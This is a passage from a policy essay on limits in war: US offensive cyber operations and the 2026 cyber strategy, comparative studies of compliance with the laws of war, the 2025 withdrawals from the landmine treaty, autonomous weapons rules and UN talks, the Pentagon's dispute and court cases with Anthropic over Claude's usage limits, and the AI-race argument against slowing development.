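The claim that the United States had been holding back was only partly true. The Washington Post reported from Snowden's documents that American intelligence agencies had carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011 alone. In 2019 the scholar Jason Healey, a former White House official, accepted that persistent engagement might reduce conflict but warned that it could also increase it, since each side would see the other's forward defence as a fresh attack. He cited Iran's behaviour after Stuxnet. He also thought the policy's supporters had not said what evidence would show that it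 was failing.

Results since then have not clearly vindicated either side. On the day of the 2018 midterm elections, Cyber Command cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that had spread propaganda in 2016, and no serious retaliation followed. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump called off an air strike and approved a cyber operation instead, which probably kept the conflict smaller. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found in surveys that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyber attack than for a bombing that did the same damage. So the critics' fear of rapid escalation looks exaggerated. But there is little sign that the operations have deterred America's rivals from hacking its networks. In 2020 security researchers discovered that Russian spies had spent months inside the networks of several US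 government departments.

### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft announced that a Chinese group it called Volt Typhoon had broken into American critical infrastructure, including on the Pacific island of Guam, where the United States has large military bases. In February 2024 American agencies said that the hackers had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims included communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The networks had little value for ordinary spying, so the agencies concluded that China was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war.

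China denied the hacking, and a Chinese government computer security centre accused American intelligence agencies of inventing the story to win funding. But The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials indirectly admitted it at a closed meeting in Geneva in December 2024, and that the Americans present took their remarks as a warning about Taiwan.

Under the 2015 norm, China has a better defence than Russia had for the Ukrainian blackouts, because nobody has shown that Volt Typhoon damaged anything. The United States would have trouble objecting on principle, since The New York Times reported in June 2019 that American hackers had placed malicious programs in the Russian power grid for use in a major conflict. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Power Grid Is an Easy Target for US Hacking* (2019) remarked that American officials seemed willing to see this published. Trump said the report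 was untrue and called it treason.

Access of this kind is a threat, and a government usually wants its rival to know about its threats. That may be why both governments allow hints to get out while officially denying everything. A warship off the coast poses a similar threat, but everyone can see it leave, whereas no outsider can confirm that hackers have left a network. A mutual promise to stay out of power grids would therefore be very hard to check.

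Persistent engagement did not stop Volt Typhoon, though it can hardly have provoked the whole campaign, since the hackers were inside some networks by early 2019. *The Cyber Gap*, a Council on Foreign Relations report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi from September 2026, concludes that the United States still lacks both the defences and the credible deterrent to deal with Chinese hacking. It recommends imposing tougher consequences on China and making American networks more resilient. Someone who thinks offence has failed could use the same record to argue for putting nearly all the effort into resilience. Most of Cyber Command's operations are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did too little or the approach doesn't work.

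### The strategy of 2026

On 6 March 2026 the White House released a seven-page national cyber strategy, according to Defense One's *Trump's new cyber strategy calls for tougher responses to threats* (2026). Its first aim is to shape how adversaries behave. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that the strategy suggests a more aggressive posture, although each of its six main parts resembles earlier policy.

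Commentators disagree about how new the 2026 US cyber strategy is. RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?*, a set of reactions from a British defence institute, includes the view that disrupting adversaries before they act is a major departure. The Strategist's *Washington’s 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* treats the strategy as the next step in a policy that began in 2018 and continued under President Biden. The second view seems closer to the truth. The biggest change is how openly the government talks about offence. MP-IDSA's *Beyond Defence*, from an Indian defence institute, notes that the strategy lists past operations as successes, including support for air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

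The Pentagon wants to do more offensive hacking. Katie Sutton, its top civilian official for cyber policy, said in September that "the demand far exceeds the supply" (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). She described cyber operations as options for leaders to use before they resort to physical force. A new military strategy would also emphasise offence, according to sources (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*). American officials now treat offensive hacking as routine, so nobody in this debate needs the plea of necessity, which is for exceptional cases.

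Under a presidential memorandum Trump issued on 12 August, vetted American security firms may spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, stresses that the firms may not strike back on their own. The government must approve each operation, and each firm must post a $1 million bond. A firm must also tell the government if it believes an operation could cause deaths or amount to an armed attack. The detailed workflow is in a classified annex. *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reports warnings about escalation and mistaken attribution. The targets are criminals, but some governments protect criminal hackers and might treat an operation against them as an attack on the state.

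### Wartime operations in 2025 and 2026

Governments at war hide their cyber operations less, though they still explain very little. Russian hackers caused another blackout in Ukraine in October 2022, according to research by the security company Mandiant (summarised in Mott 2023, *Changelog*). It coincided with Russian missile strikes on the grid, which did far more damage. In Poland, which is not at war, hackers tried in late December 2025 to sabotage more than thirty wind and solar farms and a plant that heats homes for almost half a million people. The attacks did not cut the power, and Poland's government blamed Russia for them.

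During Israel's twelve-day war with Iran in June 2025, a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow said it had destroyed data at the Iranian bank Sepah. The group also took about $90 million from an Iranian cryptocurrency exchange and made the money unusable. Researchers widely link it to Israel, which has never confirmed a connection. Nextgov's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026) reported that when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, named Cyber Command among the "first movers". He did not say what it had done. At a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) in April, the chair praised the cyber effects in that operation, in the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and in the January raid on Venezuela.

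The raid on Venezuela is the hardest of the three to assess. On 3 January 2026 American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas while much of the city was dark. Trump said the lights were off "due to a certain expertise that we have". Former officials said in Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) that the blackout looked like the work of military hackers. But CyberScoop found that a widely cited report blaming a cyberattack had offered no forensic evidence, and the physical attacks during the raid could alone explain the outage. Louise Marie Hurel adds in RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* that Venezuela's grid had been failing for years, and that bombs would have shut it down more reliably.

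If American hackers did cause the blackout, its legality depends on whether the raid was an arrest or an act of war. American officials presented it as the arrest of an indicted fugitive. If it was, the United States was at peace with Venezuela and cut off a city's electricity in the way its own 2015 norm was meant to prevent. If the raid was an act of war, the law of war applied, and the Americans needed to show that the grid was a military objective and that the harm to civilians was not excessive. Trump and Caine gave neither justification, and did not have to because they never confirmed the cyberattack.

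## When limits hold: comparative studies and the landmine treaty withdrawals

In the Second World War, the ban on gas held in Europe while the rules on submarines and bombing gave way, although the same governments were fighting the same enemies. Because anyone who studies a single weapon can find a reason for its outcome afterwards, several political scientists have compared many cases to see which explanations account for both the failures and the successes.

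### Legro's three explanations

Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) compares submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians and the use of gas, and weighs three explanations for why limits hold or fail. The first is strategic advantage, which predicts that a state will break a limit when it expects to gain more from the breach than its enemy will. The second is the strength of the rule, which predicts that the firmest rules will last longest. Legro judges firmness by how precise a rule is, how well it has survived earlier breaches and how widely governments accept it. His own explanation is military culture, meaning an armed service's settled beliefs about how to fight. It predicts that a service organised around a forbidden method will press for permission to use it, while a service that finds the method alien will hardly prepare for it.

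Rule strength poorly predicts which limits held in the Second World War. By Legro's criteria, the submarine rules were the strongest of the three, since nearly every naval power had accepted one short and exact text. The gas ban came next, and the rules on bombing, which no state had ratified, came last. In the war, the submarine rules broke first, the bombing rules followed in 1940, and the gas ban survived. Rule strength gives the right order for only one of the three possible pairs, gas ahead of bombing.

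The strategic advantage explanation is harder to judge, because its predictions depend on how one reads each balance of forces, but it does not easily explain the early choices. Germany loosened its submarine orders in 1939 when it had 57 submarines, too few to starve Britain, and it risked antagonising the United States again. Britain began bombing Germany east of the Rhine in May 1940 even though it had the smaller bomber force.

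Culture correctly predicts the outcome in all three cases. The German navy saw submarines as a way to attack trade, while the Royal Navy, which cared most about battleships, kept its submarines under the rules for longer. The RAF had justified being a separate service by its ability to bomb an enemy's homeland. Neither the German nor the British army wanted gas.

Three weapons and a handful of services are a small sample, though, and the American navy fits the theory poorly. Between the wars it trained its submarine crews mainly to sink warships, but it sent them against Japan's trade as soon as the war began because nothing else could reach it. That explains the change by military advantage rather than culture. Culture probably better explains which limits a service will push against at the start of a war than what a government will do once its first plan has failed.

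### Morrow's data on reciprocity

James Morrow, of the University of Michigan, studied far more cases, using data on the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991. He split each war into pairs of enemies and scored how well each side obeyed the law on nine issues, including gas, bombing, war at sea, prisoners and civilians. His four-level scale ran from full compliance to frequent major violations.

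Compliance with the laws of war depends most on the issue being regulated. A draft of *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009) ranks compliance best for chemical and biological weapons and worst for the treatment of civilians, about one full level apart. War at sea and bombing fall in the upper half, though below gas. Morrow thinks the order depends on how easily one soldier can break the rule on his own. A private cannot use gas unless his commanders issue it, but any private with a rifle can shoot a civilian or a man trying to surrender. When soldiers commit many violations without orders, the enemy cannot tell whether the government is trying to comply, and feuds start on the battlefield.

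The other large effect is reciprocity. If both sides have ratified the relevant treaty and one goes from full compliance to none, the other's conduct drops by about one level. These responses are between 28 and 162 per cent stronger than when one or both sides have not ratified. Retaliation rarely matches the offence exactly, but Morrow finds that joint ratification adds a modest deterrent effect. On issues governments can control most easily, both sides complied fully in 57 per cent of cases where both had ratified and 37 per cent of cases where neither had.

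Morrow's finding on timing matters for military necessity because governments usually describe a breach as an act of desperation. In his data, the risk of a first violation is highest on the first day of a war, falls by more than a third within ten days, and after a year is about an eighth of its initial level. He reasons that a state which sees an advantage in breaking a rule wants that advantage as early as possible. However, he counts even minor first violations, so the data cannot show when a state moved from small breaches to large ones. Germany's campaign of February 1917 would not count as a first violation, since its submarines had been sinking ships without warning for two years.

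Armies also seldom answered a breach of one rule by breaking a different one, though Churchill did cite the bombing of cities as a reason to consider gas. Of 28 possible links between one side's conduct on one issue and its enemy's on another, only one was significant at the 5 per cent level, about what chance would produce. However, states that behaved badly in bombing also tended to behave badly in gas warfare and at sea. Morrow suggests this may happen because a government that has openly broken one rule sees less to lose in breaking the next.

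Treaties may cause restraint, or states may ratify only the treaties they meant to keep anyway. Morrow mostly takes the second view. In an earlier article, *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), he argued that democracies signal their intentions by ratifying and then tend to comply, while ratification is a poor guide to how other governments will behave. Democracies that have not ratified have the worst record of all, partly because of the bombing campaigns of the United States and Britain. This record counts against the view that democracies hold back out of moral scruple. Non-democracies that attach reservations to a treaty commit somewhat more violations, but democracies that attach them do not.

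The law professor Adam Chilton reviewed Morrow's finished book, *Order within anarchy* (2014), in *Gaming the Laws of War*. He considers Germany's treatment of prisoners in the Second World War to be Morrow's best illustration. About 4 per cent of the Western soldiers Germany captured died in its camps, against 57 per cent of the Soviet soldiers, and the Soviet Union had not ratified the treaty on prisoners. Nazi racial policy surely explains much of that gap, so the illustration is weaker than it looks. Chilton also finds the tests hard to follow and doubts that the results will carry over to later wars. Almost every state now belongs to the Geneva Conventions, so membership no longer reveals much, and most recent wars have been fought inside states, a type of war the data leave out.

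### The evidence on civilians

In *Covenants Without the Sword*, Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco studied only the deliberate killing of civilians, in every war between states from 1900 to 2003. They found no evidence that members of the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer civilians than non-members. The same was true of democracies that had joined and of pairs of enemies that had both joined. States killed more civilians when they were fighting guerrillas or long wars of attrition, or when they wanted to conquer territory, because they expected the killing to hasten surrender or cut the enemy's production.

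This result conflicts with Morrow's less than it appears to. Civilians come last in Morrow's own ranking, and they usually cannot retaliate, so reciprocity does little to protect them. His average across nine issues can show a modest effect even if the effect on this one is close to zero. The two studies do disagree about what happens when both sides have ratified. However, one measures general compliance and the other intentional killing, and neither can observe how the same war would have gone without the treaty.

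Outsiders may supply some of the missing pressure. A later study, *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, argues that warring states are more likely to spare civilians when they expect coercion from other states. Iraq had little reason to expect that in the 1980s.

### Why states agree on so few development limits

These studies concern rules that states had already written, most of which limit the use of weapons. Limits on developing weapons are much rarer. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman start from a puzzle. When two rivals both build weapons, they often end up poorer but about as secure as if neither had, so they should be able to agree to limit their weapons and save the money.

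They argue that the obstacle is inspection. Each side needs to see enough of the other's forces to catch cheating. But an inspector who can count weapons can also learn where they are, how well the other side has protected them and what it lacks, which would help in an attack. If catching cheating requires more inspection than a state can safely allow, the two sides can't reach an agreement, even if both sincerely want one.

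Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is one of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It destroyed most of its banned weapons that year but kept obstructing the United Nations inspectors. American intelligence used the inspection mission to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed targets that included those services. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interrogator that he had also feared showing Iran how weak he was. Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in the arms races between the world wars and in the Cold War. Together, the three contests account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arms build-up over two centuries.

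The partial test ban of 1963, which followed a deadlock over inspections on Soviet soil, fits the argument well. On this view, a government that refuses a development limit may be neither bluffing nor reckless. But governments can also use the argument as a respectable excuse, and it applies only where they have looked for less revealing monitoring, which Truman's advisers did not do in 1950.

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, extends the theory to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They point out that nearly every technology has both, so dual use alone cannot explain why some limits work. They ask how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors must see more to be sure when the uses look alike, and showing them more reveals more secrets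 when the technology is widely integrated. Either difficulty can be manageable alone, but together they leave almost no room for an agreement.

Large missiles are easy to recognise and sit in a few places, so the superpowers could count them by satellite. Hacking tools are much harder to monitor, because the same code can test a network's defences or break them, and every ministry and company relies on such networks. AI software and chips pose a similar difficulty for verification. The theory better explains why states fail to agree on limits than why they abandon them. The most recent retreat is from the ban on landmines, which are simple, cheap and purely military.

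### Leaving the landmine and cluster munition treaties

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also called the Ottawa Convention, forbids its parties "under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. It therefore limits both use and development. It does not cover anti-vehicle mines or charges that a soldier sets off by hand. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

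Lithuania moved first, by leaving a different treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. The convention bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, some of which fail to explode at first and kill people years later. Lithuania's parliament voted to leave in July 2024, and the withdrawal, the first by any state, took effect on 6 March 2025. The government argued that Russia was using cluster munitions in Ukraine and that Lithuania could not risk denying itself an effective weapon. Its neighbours Latvia, Poland and Estonia had never joined. Other parties and the Red Cross protested that a treaty meant for war was of little use if states left when war seemed possible.

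Twelve days later the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They said that military threats to the NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed flexibility. Finland announced on 1 April that it also intended to leave. Finland's parliament approved withdrawal by 157 votes to 18, and the lower house of Poland's parliament approved it by 413 to 15.

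| State | Joined the Mine Ban Treaty | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five countries were at peace. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said when he announced the decision that his country faced no immediate military threat. None could have met the conditions for a plea of necessity, which requires an imminent peril, but they did not need to, because the treaty lets a party leave on six months' notice if it explains its reasons. Their reason was a forecast that Russia might attack and that mines would then make a difference.

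Russia was already outside the Mine Ban Treaty when each of them joined, but it had since invaded Ukraine in 2022 and laid mines there on an enormous scale. Belarus, the other neighbour the ministers named, is a party to the treaty, though Russian troops used its territory for the invasion.

The military case for anti-personnel mines is stronger than it was in 1996, when a study for the Red Cross reviewed 26 conflicts and found that the mines had usually had little or no effect on the outcome. In 2023 dense Russian minefields helped to stop Ukraine's counter-offensive in the south. Anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows, caused much of this effect, but anti-personnel mines laid among them make clearing a path slower and deadlier for soldiers. The military gain from leaving the treaty is therefore whatever anti-personnel mines add to a minefield of permitted weapons, and the five governments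 published little evidence of how much that is.

The harm mines cause is easier to document. The Landmine Monitor, published by campaigners for the ban, recorded more than 6,000 people killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants in 2024. About nine in ten of those whose status was known were civilians. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the Red Cross urged the five withdrawing states to stay in the treaty. The governments answered that they would mark and record their minefields and clear them after a war, though an army in retreat may not manage to do so.

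Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, regretted Finland's decision and argued that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma against mines and make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use them again. Norway's border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long, against Finland's 1,340, so Norway gives up less by forgoing mines. Still, its choice is evidence that the Russian threat did not by itself force countries to withdraw.

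Ukraine's position is different because it was already at war. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal on 29 June 2025, saying that Russia used anti-personnel mines with utter cynicism and that they often had no substitute in defence. The United States had already begun supplying Ukraine with them in late 2024. But under the treaty, a withdrawing state that is at war when its six-month notice period ends stays bound until the war ends. In July Ukraine therefore told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation, arguing that Russia's invasion had changed the circumstances in which it had joined. Other parties, including European governments that were arming Ukraine, objected that the treaty makes no provision for suspension and applies in all circumstances, so in their view Ukraine remains bound in 2026.

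The drafters wrote the wartime clause to stop governments from abandoning the ban once they were at war. It does that, but it also gives governments a reason to leave early, while war is still only a risk. Five countries at peace withdrew by giving written notice, but the country with the most urgent need has no lawful way to leave.

By mid-2026 the five were using their freedom to different degrees. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said in February that Poland would soon be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours of a threat. Finland and Lithuania had planned to start producing mines that year, partly to supply Ukraine. When the ministers recommended withdrawal, Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said his country had no plans to make, stockpile or use mines. About 160 states remain in the treaty.

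## Autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI

A landmine explodes when someone steps on it, without anyone deciding at that moment whether it should. Engineers can now build drones that work similarly, using a camera and software to find targets. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. No treaty specifically covers these weapons. The general law of war still applies, so a commander who launches one must direct it at a military objective and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Governments disagree about whether existing law is enough, and the war in Ukraine has strengthened the case against stricter rules.

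### The argument from jamming

Most small attack drones in Ukraine have a pilot who watches a video feed and steers by radio. Both armies jam the radio links. A drone also tends to lose its signal as it dives, when trees or buildings come between it and the pilot. If the link fails in the last few seconds, the drone usually misses.

Engineers on both sides have responded with software that locks on to a target the pilot picks on the screen and guides the drone the rest of the way without a link to the pilot. Kateryna Bondar estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that drones with this guidance hit their targets 70 to 80 per cent of the time, against 10 to 20 per cent for drones that pilots steer all the way. If that is roughly right, an army that insists on human control until impact needs several times as many drones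 to do the same damage.

The military need is real, but it doesn't justify every kind of autonomy. With lock-on guidance, a person still chooses the target. Both armies also fly drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, though the cable adds weight, limits range and sometimes snags.

The argument for letting software choose the target applies when jamming cuts a drone's video long before the drone arrives. The pilot then cannot see what is there, so the drone is useless unless it can find a target by itself, and a person chooses only the area. An army short of pilots has another reason to want such drones, since one person could launch many of them. Under the 1923 air rules, a crew that could not aim well enough had to leave the target alone. The 1977 Protocol requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and a commander could argue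 that jamming makes a human check infeasible.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American limit on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The Department of Defense says the policy is meant to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. This standard does not require a person to approve each attack.

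An autonomous weapon needs two rounds of approval from senior officials on top of the ordinary weapons review, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must then approve it before the armed forces can field it. Some weapons are exempt, including operator-supervised guns that defend ships against incoming missiles. A drone that only locks on to a target its pilot has chosen would normally count as semi-autonomous and also be exempt.

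Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The rule therefore includes a necessity exception, and the department that wants the weapon decides whether the need exists. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for keeping the waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report and explain any waiver within 30 days, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

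It is unclear how much the review has restrained anyone. After the revision, Breaking Defense quoted a Pentagon statement that seems to mean no weapon had ever had to go through the review, either because nobody had proposed one that met the criteria or because officials had waived the requirement. The directive also excludes autonomous cyber weapons, as DefenseScoop (2023) reported.

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the software that links the steps from finding a target to striking it. Such software can shape an attack even when a person gives the final order. The American military has confirmed using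 advanced AI tools in the war with Iran and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. That assurance is weaker if the person approving a target has only seconds to consider the software's recommendation.

Meanwhile the Pentagon is reorganising around these weapons. On 30 September Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the American military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Each armed service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines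 to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If Legro is right about military culture, the new command may matter more than the wording of the directive. The RAF justified its independence by its ability to bomb cities, and a command that exists to use autonomous weapons will have a similar reason to resist limits on them.

### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons including mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

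At the November 2026 review conference, more than 100 states wanted a binding treaty. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating it within a year. Russia delayed the start of the conference with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

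The UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva ended on the morning of 21 November, after an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections. The parties gave their experts two years to work out an instrument "by consensus" but did not decide whether it would be binding. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, treats this as a failure. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) is more hopeful, though it notes that countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, are reluctant to accept binding rules. The states have at least moved from discussion to drafting, but Russia and the United States can each still block the text in 2028.

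The majority could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the convention. In 1996 the convention produced only weak rules on landmines, and Canada invited willing governments to negotiate the Mine Ban Treaty separately. That treaty greatly reduced the use of mines, but the United States, Russia and China did not join. If those three also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not cover the countries best able to build them. It might still stigmatize the weapons, as Norway's foreign minister argued the mine ban had done for mines.

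### The Shenzhen understanding

The day before the Geneva talks ended, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026).

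Bessent's words do not specify how a human must be "involved" in an attack. An officer who approves each target is involved, but so is one who launches a hundred drones towards a town and lets them search. It is also unclear which AI he meant. The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes him referring to military decisions that "SI" makes, apparently meaning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If he meant only that, the understanding does not cover the drones now in use.

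Presidents Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is easier to interpret because it concerns a single, rare decision. Neither country could easily check whether the other was keeping the broader promise, since a drone that waits for a person's approval and one that does not may differ only in a software setting. Still, the two governments have accepted in principle that some limits on military AI are possible despite their competition.

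### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, the strictest limit on American use of AI in autonomous weapons came from a supplier, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company had worked with American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its contract terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". These limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic could neither see what the military asked Claude nor switch it off. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the emails and documents behind these details.

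In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Or he might obtain Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets officials compel companies to supply the government.

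Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That same morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the department, emailed the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

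The department mainly objected to a company setting limits on the military. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said decisions about them belonged to the president and the American people. The Pentagon said it wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons without human involvement, according to a Fox News story republished by the radio station WFMD. Michael also raised practical concerns, writing that Anthropic might disable or alter its model in the middle of a war, and that at a meeting in December the company had wanted the department to call it in real time to request exceptions.

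*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes a more moderate version of this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks commanders face uncertainty if a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses. The worry is reasonable because an officer in battle should not have to interpret a software company's terms of service.

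Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake would be. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address". The first reason could stop applying as models improve, and the Pentagon could test Claude's reliability itself. The second would apply until Congress changed the law. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

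Much of the disagreement is about what "lawful" means. Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit any weapon, and the United States has not joined any treaty on autonomous weapons, so "all lawful uses" would include a weapon that chose its own targets if it otherwise complied with the law of war. On this point the contract had a firm prohibition, while the government's own rules required only a review that officials could waive.

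The military also had little need for these particular uses of Claude, because it could buy what it wanted elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. One company's refusal can do little to limit a government when other companies are willing to sell.

### Two courts, two answers

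Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws against it, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic 2026). In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair procedure.

The law at issue in her case contains a test much like Hayashi's conditions for military necessity. The secretary must find that excluding a supplier is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Hegseth had signed a letter stating both, but the judge found no record that the department had considered any alternative. She also found that Anthropic could not alter a model once the military had it, and that officials were still seeking the company's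 help with its newer model, Mythos. The threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a danger. The judge stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the other law, gave the department much more latitude. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion, saying it would not lightly manage "how, and through whom, the Department of War secures vital AI technology" during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. On 25 September the court ruled for the department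 by two votes to one, finding that the secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology.

If both rulings stand, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and the work its contractors do on them, but may not forbid those contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic argues that the September decision, if it stands, would expose any American company to punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand,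 according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

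## The argument that the AI race leaves no choice

Anthropic wanted to limit what the American military did with AI, while other people want to limit how fast companies develop it. The usual objection to slowing development is that the United States cannot do so because China would get ahead. A similar argument persuaded Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

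The best-known version of the claim is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Dodge and Hochberg make a blunter case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. At its strongest, the argument is that once AI can do most AI research itself, progress may speed up so much that a lead of a few months turns into lasting military superiority, and China will not give up its chance of gaining it. American companies would obey a treaty because courts would make them, while the Chinese Communist Party could ignore it without inspectors noticing. On this view, a slowdown would change who builds the most powerful AI without making it any safer, so the United States should win and use its lead to make the technology safe.

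The argument has five premises:

1. A lead would be decisive and hard to recover.
2. The rival will not stop.
3. Limits would slow the United States more than the rival.
4. Nobody can verify compliance.
5. The winner can control what it builds.

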